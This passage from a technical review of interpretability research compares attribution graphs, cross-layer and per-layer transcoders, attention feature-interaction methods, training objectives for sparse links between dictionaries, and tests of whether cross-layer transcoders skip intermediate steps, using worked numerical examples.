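| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph rather than from errors. It counts pruned nodes as errors, so it falls as the graph gets smaller. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group similar latents by hand, because no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough. The simple diagrams they publish therefore show only a selection from the pruned graph, and they did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

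Pruning can't recover what the original graph lacks. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request with scrambled letters, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the refusal back to the request. Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, latents for a known person can switch off latents for "can't answer". To find such cases, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and studied the latents active in at least one of the two.

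### Shorter paths, similar completeness

Ameisen and colleagues used three measures to compare graphs from CLTs and per-layer transcoders for their 18-layer model, both with 10 million latents. Path length is the average number of edges between the input tokens and the output, with paths weighted by their strength. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to errors.

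In the "hot dog" example, suppose "dog" and "preceded by *hot*" come entirely from the input tokens. The replacement score is then $0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65$. The output gets 80% of its input from nodes other than errors, "food" gets 75%, and "dog" and "preceded by *hot*" each get 100%. Weighting these shares by influence, with a weight of 1 for the output, gives a completeness score of about 0.84. The replacement score is lower because researchers can't trace a path back to the input if there is an error anywhere along it.

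| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | An analogy about capital cities |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | A sentence that ends in "telephone" |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | A sentence that ends in "telephone" |

These figures describe individual example graphs, and the path lengths come from a different prompt than the scores. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts. They found that switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change of method, and that adding latents also helped, with diminishing returns.

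The completeness scores are nearly the same, so in this example, CLT latents don't explain one another's inputs much better than per-layer latents do. The difference in replacement scores could come mostly from path length. If each node gets 80% of its input from something other than errors, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about $0.8^{2.3} = 0.60$ of the influence, while 78% and 3.7 steps give about 0.40. These are close to the actual scores, although the calculation is rough and combines figures from two prompts. The advantage of a CLT therefore depends heavily on whether leaving steps out is justified. Merging duplicates makes the graph easier to read, but merging steps that the model really takes also shortens the path and could raise the score.

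A replication by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind also found an advantage for CLTs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained several kinds of transcoder, with roughly equal numbers of weights, on GPT-2 and compared their replacement scores on 260 prompts. CLTs generally scored highest, but per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. The results for Llama 3.2 1B were similar.

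They also tried adding a linear connection from each MLP's input to its output, which does not count towards sparsity. This reduced the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders but did not generally improve the replacement score on GPT-2, possibly because the linear connection passes on errors from earlier layers. In another experiment, they trained transcoders with such connections to match the original model's predictions more closely. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a substitute that predicts the model's output better doesn't necessarily give a more complete graph.

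Training a very sparse transcoder or pruning heavily can produce a small graph, but in the replication, doing some of both worked better than relying on either alone. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a transcoder should have about 5 to 10 times as many active latents as the final graph needs.

### Connections that hold across prompts

An attribution graph applies to one prompt, but part of each edge is the same on every prompt. In the example with an edge of 1.6, this part is 0.8, the total overlap between the source's decoder vectors and the target's encoder. It is called the virtual weight between the two latents. Virtual weights depend only on the CLT's weights, so in principle one could use them to map the whole CLT without choosing a prompt.

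Millions of latents share a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions, so many of their vectors overlap by accident. Suppose a latent for tax law has a virtual weight of 1.2 to the "food" latent, but the two are never active together. The map would show a stronger connection from tax law than from "dog", even though tax law never contributes to "food". Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They sampled 1,000 latents from the 18-layer model's CLT and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a substantial share connected latents that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because some of these pairs might be active together on other text.

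To filter out such connections, they multiply the virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two latents are active together:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. TWERA is the source's average contribution through the residual stream, with more weight given to tokens on which the target is strongly active. If "dog" always has an activation of 2 when "food" is active, the result is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. For tax law, the result is zero. When Ameisen and colleagues applied TWERA to a latent that promotes the names of games, many more of its strongest connections made sense.

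The correction can also give a latent a high score mainly because it is often active, even if its weight is small. Suppose a latent for English text has a virtual weight of only 0.1 to "food" but always has an activation of 1 when "food" is active. Its score is 0.1. Another latent has a weight of 2 but is active, also with strength 1, on only 1% of the tokens where "food" is active. If "food" always has the same strength, this latent scores 0.02. The English-text latent therefore ranks higher, even though its weight is a twentieth of the other's. Some extremely small weights also have large scores in real data.

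Inhibition is a more serious problem. If one latent always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and the score is zero, however important the connection is. The score also covers only direct connections through the residual stream, not those through attention. A simpler solution is to study only the latents active on a narrow set of prompts, which worked well for addition. For most other topics, Ameisen and colleagues found connections across prompts hard to understand. In the replication, Lindsey and colleagues compare attribution graphs to a record of one run of a program, and suggest merging graphs from many prompts to find the general algorithm.

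### What frozen attention leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, a strong edge connects the latents for "Sally" at the name's first mention to the output. The graph therefore shows that the model copied the name, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

Earlier research had already explained this kind of copying, known as induction, in simpler models. One attention head marks "Sally" as a word that follows "Aunt". When the model reaches the second "Aunt", another head attends to a word with that mark and copies it. The graph shows the copying step but doesn't explain why the head attends to "Sally", because the method holds attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can do worse than older ones on such prompts.

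This gap matters for composition because the search itself combines features. A head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and attends more to tokens with a higher score. Let $x_q$ and $x_k$ be the residual stream at the two positions, and let the matrix $W_{QK}$ combine the head's query and key weights. The score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$. If SAEs break the two streams into latents with activations $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, this becomes

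$$\sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms with constant offsets or errors}.$$

Each term in the sum is a product, so it is zero unless both latents are active. For example, a query latent with activation 2, a key latent with activation 3 and an interaction of 0.5 add 3 to the score. Attention can therefore detect a combination of features at two different tokens without an MLP. An analysis that freezes attention patterns misses this step.

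### Attributing attention to pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) used these products to add the missing explanation to attribution graphs. Earlier researchers had calculated them for selected heads, but using them in a graph also requires knowing which heads carried each edge. This is difficult with transcoders because information can pass through a different head at each layer. With 12 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them all, there are $13^5 = 371{,}293$ routes through five layers, not counting the different tokens a route can pass through.

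Kamath and colleagues solved this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through only one head at a time, and they can calculate each head's share. But the edges again pass through the model's MLPs, so they may be valid only for one prompt, a problem that transcoders had removed. They also tried keeping transcoders and adding SAEs for the attention outputs, and replacing the attention layers with a kind of transcoder. Both accumulated more reconstruction error, so errors dominated the graphs.

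Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the search on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. At the first "Sally", latents for a first name interact with latents for a title at "Aunt". Heads then attend to "Aunt" and copy information from it, which activates latents for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally" only in these heads' attention score calculations, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. With the attention patterns of the other heads frozen, fewer than half as many were enough, so later heads probably compensate when earlier ones stop attending. The account still leaves out position,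 which should matter when a text mentions several aunts.

Another prompt is the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?". When the model answers "yes", latents at "banana" contribute to a latent for plausible properties. With "red" instead of "yellow", they contribute to a latent for contradictory statements. The input latents do not clearly differ between the two cases, but different attention heads carry the edges. In one set of heads, the pair "banana" and "yellow" raises the attention score, and the pair "banana" and "red" lowers it. The other set does the opposite. Kamath and colleagues kept the word "yellow" in the prompt but suppressed a "yellow" latent and activated a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The model's answer changed from "yes" to "no".

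The researchers expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the stated color, but they found no clear evidence of this. The heads seem to check directly whether the two features fit together. The same heads respond to correct and incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, much as they respond to correct and incorrect banana colors. The new feature here depends on a combination that the edges alone would not have revealed.

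Kamath and colleagues got a less complete result for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model selects answer B because the heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" latents. The researchers could change the model's choice by suppressing these latents at B and activating them at A or C. But they couldn't determine how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because errors obscured the contributions from the question.

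The products explain a head's score for each token, but a head's attention to one token also depends on the scores of all the others. An important reason for attending to "Sally" may be that something lowered another word's score. Kamath and colleagues can look up these negative contributions, but they still have to search for the important ones by hand. There are also many pairs to consider. One head has 10,000 if 100 latents are active at each of two tokens.

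In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) instead look for the low-dimensional signals in the residual stream that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying what individual attention heads do across many texts. In the case studies, Kamath and colleagues labelled heads by their role on a single prompt and did not expect that to be their only role elsewhere. A tool like HeadVis could help with this limitation.

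## Training dictionaries so that the links between layers are sparse

Two dictionaries that each use only 32 latents per token can still have 32 × 32 = 1,024 links between them on that token. The training losses of SAEs and CLTs favour few active latents but do not penalise the number of links, so researchers usually train first and prune afterwards. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, describes the risk that analysing each layer's activations in isolation will find features that explain the statistics of the activations rather than the features the model's computations use.

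Several newer methods therefore make the links part of the training objective, so that training favours dictionaries in which each latent depends on few others.

### Penalising slopes across an MLP

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. Let $s_j$ be the activation of latent $j$ before the MLP and $t_i$ the activation of latent $i$ after it. To get from one set to the other, they decode the input latents, run the model's own MLP on the result, and encode its output. The Jacobian is the table of slopes of this function:

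$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial t_i}{\partial s_j}$$

If $J_{ij}$ is zero, a small change in latent $j$ has no effect on latent $i$. The loss adds the absolute slopes to the two reconstruction errors,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}| ,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $k$ is the number of active latents in each SAE. With $\lambda = 0$, this is the same as training two separate SAEs.

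With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, so Farnik and colleagues compute the slopes between those and set the rest to zero. For $k = 32$, that leaves 1,024 entries per token. For a standard MLP, each entry is the product $e_i \cdot W_{\text{out}}\, G(h)\, W_{\text{in}}\, d_j$, which also gives the effect through the MLP between latents of two separate SAEs. Computing all the entries takes three matrix multiplications. On Pythia 70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes and training one ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty added about 6 minutes to the time needed to train two SAEs.

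The main experiments used Pythia 410M. With $\lambda$ around 0.5, far fewer slopes were above 0.01 than with ordinary SAEs, while the reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well. A language model could describe the latents about as well as those of ordinary SAEs. A stronger penalty damaged reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't know why. The slopes become small but not exactly zero, so the number of links depends on the chosen threshold.

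A control experiment used a model with random weights. With both kinds of SAE, the Jacobian was sparser for the trained model than for the random one, and the penalty made a much larger difference in the trained model. This is encouraging because Heap and colleagues had earlier found that ordinary SAE latents got roughly equal interpretability scores on trained and random models. But randomising the whole model's weights changes the MLP's inputs as well as the MLP, so the sparse links could come from what the MLP has learned to compute or from the more orderly activations it receives.

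A slope also describes only a small change, and combining features often involves a threshold. Farnik and colleagues therefore subtracted 1 from the activation of one input latent at a time (the median activation was 2.5). For 97.7% of 10 million pairs of latents, the slope predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly. They conclude that the MLP is mostly linear when described in terms of these latents.

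However, the "hot dog" neuron would also pass this test. When $a = b = 1$, the output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is 1, and removing either input lowers it by 1, matching the slopes. Removing both also lowers it by 1, although the two slopes add up to 2. Changing one latent at a time can therefore make a strict combination look linear. Some of the linearity also comes from the choice of dictionary, since the share of linear relationships was higher with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones for the same MLP.

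The slopes can change from token to token, so an output latent might depend on three input latents for any one token but on three hundred different ones over a long text. Farnik and colleagues compare sparse links to a Python function with 5 arguments instead of 32,000, but the 5 arguments may differ from call to call.

The crosscoder penalty in *Interactions between crosscoder features* acts inside the MLP instead, on all but the largest contribution to each neuron. It raised the largest contribution's share of the total from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising the share to 80% increased the error by about 20%, and raising it to 92% increased the error by about 25%.

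The penalty does more harm than these increases suggest. At the penalty strength that gave 80%, the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the second layer recovered only half as much of the language model's performance as it did without the penalty. The method also doesn't produce a graph of how later latents depend on earlier ones, because it links latents to neurons and each crosscoder latent stands for the same feature at every layer. It does identify pairs of latents that influence the same neuron, which could help researchers decide where to look for a composed feature.

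### Predicting the next layer's latents

Jacobian SAEs cover only one MLP at a time. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, connect dictionaries throughout the model by training the latents at each layer to predict those at the next.

At layer $t$, an encoder turns the residual stream into a list of latent activations $z^{(t)}$, of which at most $K$ are nonzero. A decoder uses them to predict the residual stream at layer $t+1$, and the encoder of layer $t+1$ turns that prediction into predicted latents $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$. Training minimises

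$$\lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ comes from the model's actual residual stream at layer $t+1$.

Training has two phases. In the first, the latents learn to predict the next layer's residual stream, with $K = 64$. In the second, $K$ falls to 32 and the latents learn to predict the next layer's latents instead. This phase starts at the last layer, where the latents have to preserve the model's output probabilities, and works back to the first. Each dictionary stays fixed once the preceding layer's dictionary starts training, because otherwise the two could make the prediction easier by both becoming less informative. Running the second phase from the first layer to the last gave weaker results in steering tests on all eight language models.

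Kaneko and colleagues compared their method with seven others on models from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B. These included SAEs, per-layer transcoders, CLTs, crosscoders, and end-to-end SAEs, which train their latents to preserve the language model's output. To measure how concentrated the links are, they multiplied each latent's decoder direction by all the next layer's encoder directions and calculated what share of the total absolute weight was in the five strongest links:

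| GPT-2 Large | Share of weight in the five strongest links |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 23% |
| CLT | 34% |
| Crosscoder | 37% |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 55% |

Sparse-to-sparse dictionaries had the most concentrated links on all eight models. Kaneko and colleagues trained these dictionaries on the same text as the others but went through it twice, so they also ran a control whose second phase kept the dense residual stream as its target. The control's links were much less concentrated, so the gain comes from predicting latents, not from the extra training.

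But Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that this measure overlaps with the training objective. A control that learned a direct map from one layer's latents to the next layer's averaged 77%, even though its latents no longer had to describe the residual stream. Concentrated links are evidently easy to produce by training for them.

The geometry is another reason for caution, because these dictionaries have 16 latents per dimension and their encoder directions must overlap. If all the encoder vectors had the same length and were spread evenly over the space, the five strongest links could carry at most 5/16, or 31%, of the weight. A share of 55% means the encoder vectors are very uneven in length or direction. If a few latents have much longer encoder vectors than the rest, they will be the strongest targets of almost every earlier latent, and the links will look concentrated even though they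 aren't specific to particular earlier latents.

Kaneko and colleagues also tested how well a linear formula predicts the next layer's latents before the TopK step selects the active ones. On average, it explained 59% of the variance with sparse-to-sparse dictionaries and 31% with ordinary SAEs. Copying the residual stream unchanged explained 32%. The score for ordinary SAEs may therefore reflect little more than how slowly the stream changes between layers.

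The steering results depend less on the objective. Kaneko and colleagues changed latents at every layer to make text more positive or negative, or to make the model choose true answers. They adjusted the strength so that every method changed the next-token probabilities by the same amount. Sparse-to-sparse had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy in choosing true answers rose by 55 percentage points, compared with 47 for the next best method. These gains are very large for such a small change in the model's probabilities, so they need replication. Steering also doesn't test individual links, because a set of latents can change sentiment even if the links between them are wrong.

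Some chains of links look meaningful. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" has a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17. Elsewhere, a latent for speech splits into one for what someone said and another for who said it, and several attribution latents merge. These could be steps in a computation, but Kaneko and colleagues have not traced them causally through the model.

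This method also can't capture composition that depends on attention bringing in information from other tokens, because it predicts each token's latents only from the latents at the same token one layer earlier. If attention brings "preceded by *hot*" to the word "dog" during that layer, the earlier latents at "dog" can't predict it. The method will do better with features that persist or that combine information already present at the token.

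### Deciding in advance which latents may connect

A stricter approach lets each latent receive input from only a small set of earlier latents, and this set is the same for all text. An early experiment tried this with CLTs on Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. Each layer had a CLT for the MLP output and an SAE for the attention output, so the links could pass through both kinds of block.

The method multiplies each virtual weight $V_{ij}$, from latent $j$ to latent $i$, by a switch $M_{ij}$ that is either 1 or 0. Ignoring attention and constant offsets, the activation of a latent is

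$$\tilde{f}_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j M_{ij} V_{ij}\, \tilde{f}_j\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the dictionary's activation function. If a switch is 0, the two latents have no direct connection on any text.

Gradient descent can't train an on/off switch directly, because the switch's setting can't change by a small amount. Each switch therefore has an underlying value between 0 and 1, and the link is on when this value is above 0.5. The forward pass uses the rounded value, but the backward pass computes the gradient as if no rounding had happened. A penalty pushes the values down, so a link stays on only if it reduces the error enough.

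The dictionaries run in two modes during training. In the ordinary mode, they take the original model's activations as input. In the sparse mode, each latent gets its input from the permitted earlier latents, while the attention patterns and normalisation factors still come from the original model. The loss combines the reconstruction errors of both modes, a term that keeps the sparse mode close to the ordinary one, and the penalty on links. Without the ordinary mode, errors from early layers would make training unstable, and the sparse mode could learn to reproduce the model's activations through entirely different steps from the model's own.

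Reconstruction error fell as the number of links increased, until extra links stopped helping because errors accumulate from layer to layer even with every link on. The error was high throughout, and many latents never fired. Ordinary dictionaries trained in the same way had about as many inactive latents, so at least some of the problem comes from other parts of the training.

In a run with a median of about 100 links per latent, many latents and links made sense, but they were far from simple. For example, a latent for capitalised words after "of" had 169 links to earlier latents. This count excludes the token embeddings, which every latent could take input from without restriction. It isn't clear that these links explain more than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries. A clear improvement might require fewer than 20 links per latent.

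Fixed links have advantages over filtering virtual weights after training. The penalty can remove accidental links between latents that are never active together while keeping inhibitory links, which TWERA can miss. But the compute required grows quickly, because two dictionaries with 16,384 latents each have about 268 million possible links, and the number of dictionary pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

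The methods differ in what they simplify, and most have been limited to small models:

| Method | What training simplifies | Are the links the same on all text? | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian SAEs | Slopes between latents before and after one MLP | No | Pythia, up to 410M parameters |
| Interaction penalty for crosscoders | Contributions of latents to each MLP neuron | No | Mainly a 33M model, with similar trade-offs in larger Pythia models |
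| Sparse-to-sparse | Prediction of the next layer's latents | The weights are, but weak links remain | Eight models up to Gemma 2 2B, and one run on Mistral 7B |
| Sparsely connected CLTs | The set of permitted links | Yes | Pythia 70M |

### When no single dictionary suits every computation

Training for sparse links can discourage composed latents, because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one link from "red" than for three links from "red triangle", "red circle" and "red square".

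But in the Pythia 70M experiment, feature splitting sometimes hid the direction that the next step used. Suppose a later latent depends only on whether the text mentions an animal. One link from an "animal" latent would be enough, but if the dictionary has separate latents for elephants, lizards, cats and so on, the later latent may need hundreds of links. Even an "animal" latent may not be enough, because feature absorption could leave it inactive on the word "elephant". *A is for Absorption* traces this problem to training for sparsity.

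Matryoshka SAEs may reduce this problem, but Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that it may be fundamental to dictionaries of activations. Suppose that a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of the residual stream, and that these dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. One circuit reads the "elephant" direction to recall facts about elephants. Another reads the "furry" direction to infer that someone with an allergy might have a problem. If $f_i$ are the animal directions and $g_j$ the attribute directions, this part of the stream has two equally good descriptions:

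$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i f_i = \sum_{j=1}^{50} r_j g_j$$

If the dictionary's features represent animals, the elephant circuit is simple, but the allergy circuit has up to 1,000 links. If they represent attributes, the allergy circuit has one link and the elephant circuit has 50.

Putting both sets into one dictionary doesn't solve the problem, because the two sums add up to $2h$. Halving all the activations corrects the reconstruction, but then the elephant circuit gets half its input from the "elephant" latent and half from 50 attribute latents, and the allergy circuit gets a similar mixture. No encoder can avoid this, because the activations that would make both circuits simple don't add up to $h$.

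One objection is that the attributes are the model's real features and "elephant" is just a common combination of them. This model can't represent an elephant independently of its usual attributes, so it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replies that some circuits still read the "elephant" direction, and that a graph made only of attributes would make those circuits hard to recognise. He expects such cases to be common, but the example is hypothetical and doesn't show how often they occur in trained models.

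The discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* extends the problem of composed latents to standard transcoders and crosscoders. These dictionaries use more information about the model than an SAE trained on one layer, but they can also fail to show whether the model uses "red" and "square" separately or together. The discussion acknowledges that this is not a conclusive argument against studying activations. Some readers replied that a dictionary can be useful if people understand its concepts, even if the model divides them up differently.

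Parameter decomposition splits the model's weights, so it doesn't need a single dictionary of activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One piece can read "elephant" while another reads "furry", and their directions don't have to add up to the activation. Training looks for a small set of necessary pieces on each token and requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is partly or completely removed. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the method found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 were needed per token. Using only those pieces raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The method needed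 fewer active units than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders for the same performance, but it had no clear advantage when the methods were trained on matching objectives. The pieces also failed a more demanding version of the removal test. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 to 25 when the search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove was extended from 20 steps to 160.

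## Whether cross-layer transcoders skip real intermediate steps

A single CLT latent can contribute to the predicted outputs of several MLPs, which is useful when those MLPs all strengthen the same feature. But when feature A produces feature B in one layer, and B produces feature C in the next, a CLT can predict both MLP outputs using latents that detect only A and write B to the first output and C to the second. The graph then links A to B and A to C, but not B to C. For example, it might link "dog" and "preceded by *hot*" directly to "a meal at a ball game", even if the model computed "food" as an intermediate step.

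Georg Lange and colleagues tested for this problem in a one-week project, described in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They count a circuit as faithful only if it contains the intermediate steps the model actually takes. In cross-layer superposition, the later layer doesn't use what the earlier one added, so merging the two loses nothing. To distinguish this from a real intermediate step, they suggest checking whether B and C have nearly orthogonal directions. This check isn't decisive, because a single feature can also change direction from layer to layer. A better test, which they also suggest, is to stop B from reaching the later layer and see whether C disappears.

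### A network that needs two steps

Lange and colleagues built a small network by hand, so they knew exactly what it computes. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each of which is $+1$ (true) or $-1$ (false). Its task is $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$, which is true if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The first MLP has four neurons:

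$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Neuron $e$ is 1 if $a$ is true and $b$ is false, and 0 otherwise. Neuron $f$ covers the opposite case, and $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second MLP has a single neuron,

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. All nine values have their own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

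They then trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough latents and a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly using eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight each activate on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values.

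A simplified version of one of these latents is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$. It is 1 when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four latents like this can compute $i$ directly from the inputs, as a lookup table would.

An intervention shows the difference. For the input $a = c = 1$ and $b = d = -1$, $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If a researcher removes $e$ from the residual stream before the second MLP, the real network computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0+0+1+0-1) = 0$. But the lookup latent has already fired, so the CLT still predicts 1. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did better. Their second-layer latents read only from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and fired only when the answer was true.

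One reader said that the example would be more convincing if the CLT also gave wrong outputs on inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$. The simplified lookup latents do fail on such inputs. For $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network has $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but all four lookup latents give 0. Lange liked the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than correct outputs on unfamiliar inputs, because two systems can both multiply any numbers correctly by different methods. The reader answered that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about such inputs. However, researchers also use circuits to predict what happens when someone changes an intermediate value, and two systems that agree on every input can still react differently to that change.

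Another reader pointed out that a single MLP could do the whole task and asked whether the missing step matters. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps and a CLT is supposed to show how this network solves the task, not just reproduce its outputs.

### Why the shortcut has a lower penalty

A CLT's sparsity penalty depends on the joint norm of each latent's decoder vectors. If a latent writes to four layers with vectors of length 1, the joint norm is

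$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = 2,$$

whereas four latents that each write to one layer have a total norm of 4. In a TopK CLT, which limits only the number of active latents, extra decoder vectors cost nothing at all. Once an early latent is active, it is therefore cheaper to let it write to later layers than to activate new latents there.

In the XOR network, a faithful dictionary needs three active latents when the answer is true, such as those for $e$, $g$ and $i$. If each has an activation and decoder norm of 1, their total sparsity penalty is 3, ignoring the tanh. A single lookup latent can write $e$ and $g$ to the first MLP output and $i$ to the second. Its joint decoder norm is $\sqrt{3}$, so its penalty is about 1.73.

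Lange and colleagues think the most promising remedy is to sum the norms of a latent's decoder vectors, as the crosscoder penalty does. Writing to several layers then no longer reduces the penalty, but the sum doesn't favor the correct chain. In the XOR network, the lookup latent's penalty would be $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$, still less than 3, because the latent also merges $e$ and $g$ within the first layer. If the lookup table had a separate latent for each of the eight inputs that make exactly one XOR true, its penalty would be no higher than the faithful dictionary's on any input. The table would need 12 latents, which would fit in the CLT because it had 32 per layer.

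The number of latents is the main obstacle to such shortcuts. If the network had to check $k$ pairs instead of two, it would need $2k+1$ neurons, but a lookup table would need $2^k$ latents just for the inputs that make the answer true. Going from two pairs to ten would raise the number of neurons from 5 to 21 and the number of latents from 4 to 1,024. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may be impractical for more complex computations, so the toy network shows that a CLT can skip a step but not how often this happens in language models.

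### Activity in the earliest layers

If CLTs move work into early latents, more latents should be active in the first layers than in later ones. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active per layer. The CLTs often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later layers. The per-layer transcoders had a similar number at every layer, so the pattern isn't simply due to GPT-2's activations.

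But a faithful CLT could produce the same pattern. For example, every MLP might amplify the same 10 features from the first layer, while each later MLP also computes three new ones. Per-layer transcoders would then need 10 latents at the first layer and 13 at each later one. A CLT would need 10 at the first layer and only 3 at each later one, without skipping any step. The uneven L0 shows that CLTs shift activity to earlier layers, as they are designed to, but not whether they lose intermediate features.

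Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B from an openly available CLT with graphs from Gemma Scope's per-layer transcoders. The prompts were memorised texts, sentences written for the experiment, and text from the internet. Their write-up gives the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The running total grew roughly in proportion to depth with the per-layer transcoders, whereas nearly all of it came from the first two layers with the CLT.

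The difference is striking because latents in the other 24 layers have almost no role. However, some concentration is expected here too, since a CLT latent in the first layer can write to all 26 MLP outputs and its contribution includes all of these writes. The two sets of transcoders also come from different training runs with different settings, so part of the difference may be unrelated to writing across layers.

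A reader who had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 reported that the summed penalty made little difference to how L0 varied between layers. It also widened the range of decoder norms and activations, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to choose. This is an informal report without published figures, but it suggests that the joint norm isn't the only reason for the concentration.

Another option is to let latents write only to nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT has 3,240 decoder blocks, but limiting each latent to about five layers reduces that to roughly 400. The limited CLT would need much less compute, and its latents couldn't write directly from the first layer to the last, but it could still skip a step between neighbouring layers. Lange and colleagues also propose rewarding latents that follow the activity of the model's own neurons. They have not systematically tested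 any of these changes.

### Two accounts of a memorised licence

The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts the word "sell" almost with certainty. It could be recalling the memorised sentence, using general knowledge of grammar and licences, or both. Lange and colleagues found that the two kinds of transcoder suggest different answers.

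In the per-layer graph, two groups of late latents promote "sell". One promotes forms of the word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs, such as "build" or "install". Earlier latents respond to "and/or" and to the context of a software licence. Words in the licence also link directly to the "sell" group, which could reflect memorisation. According to this graph, the model uses its general knowledge and adds a small correction for the exact text.

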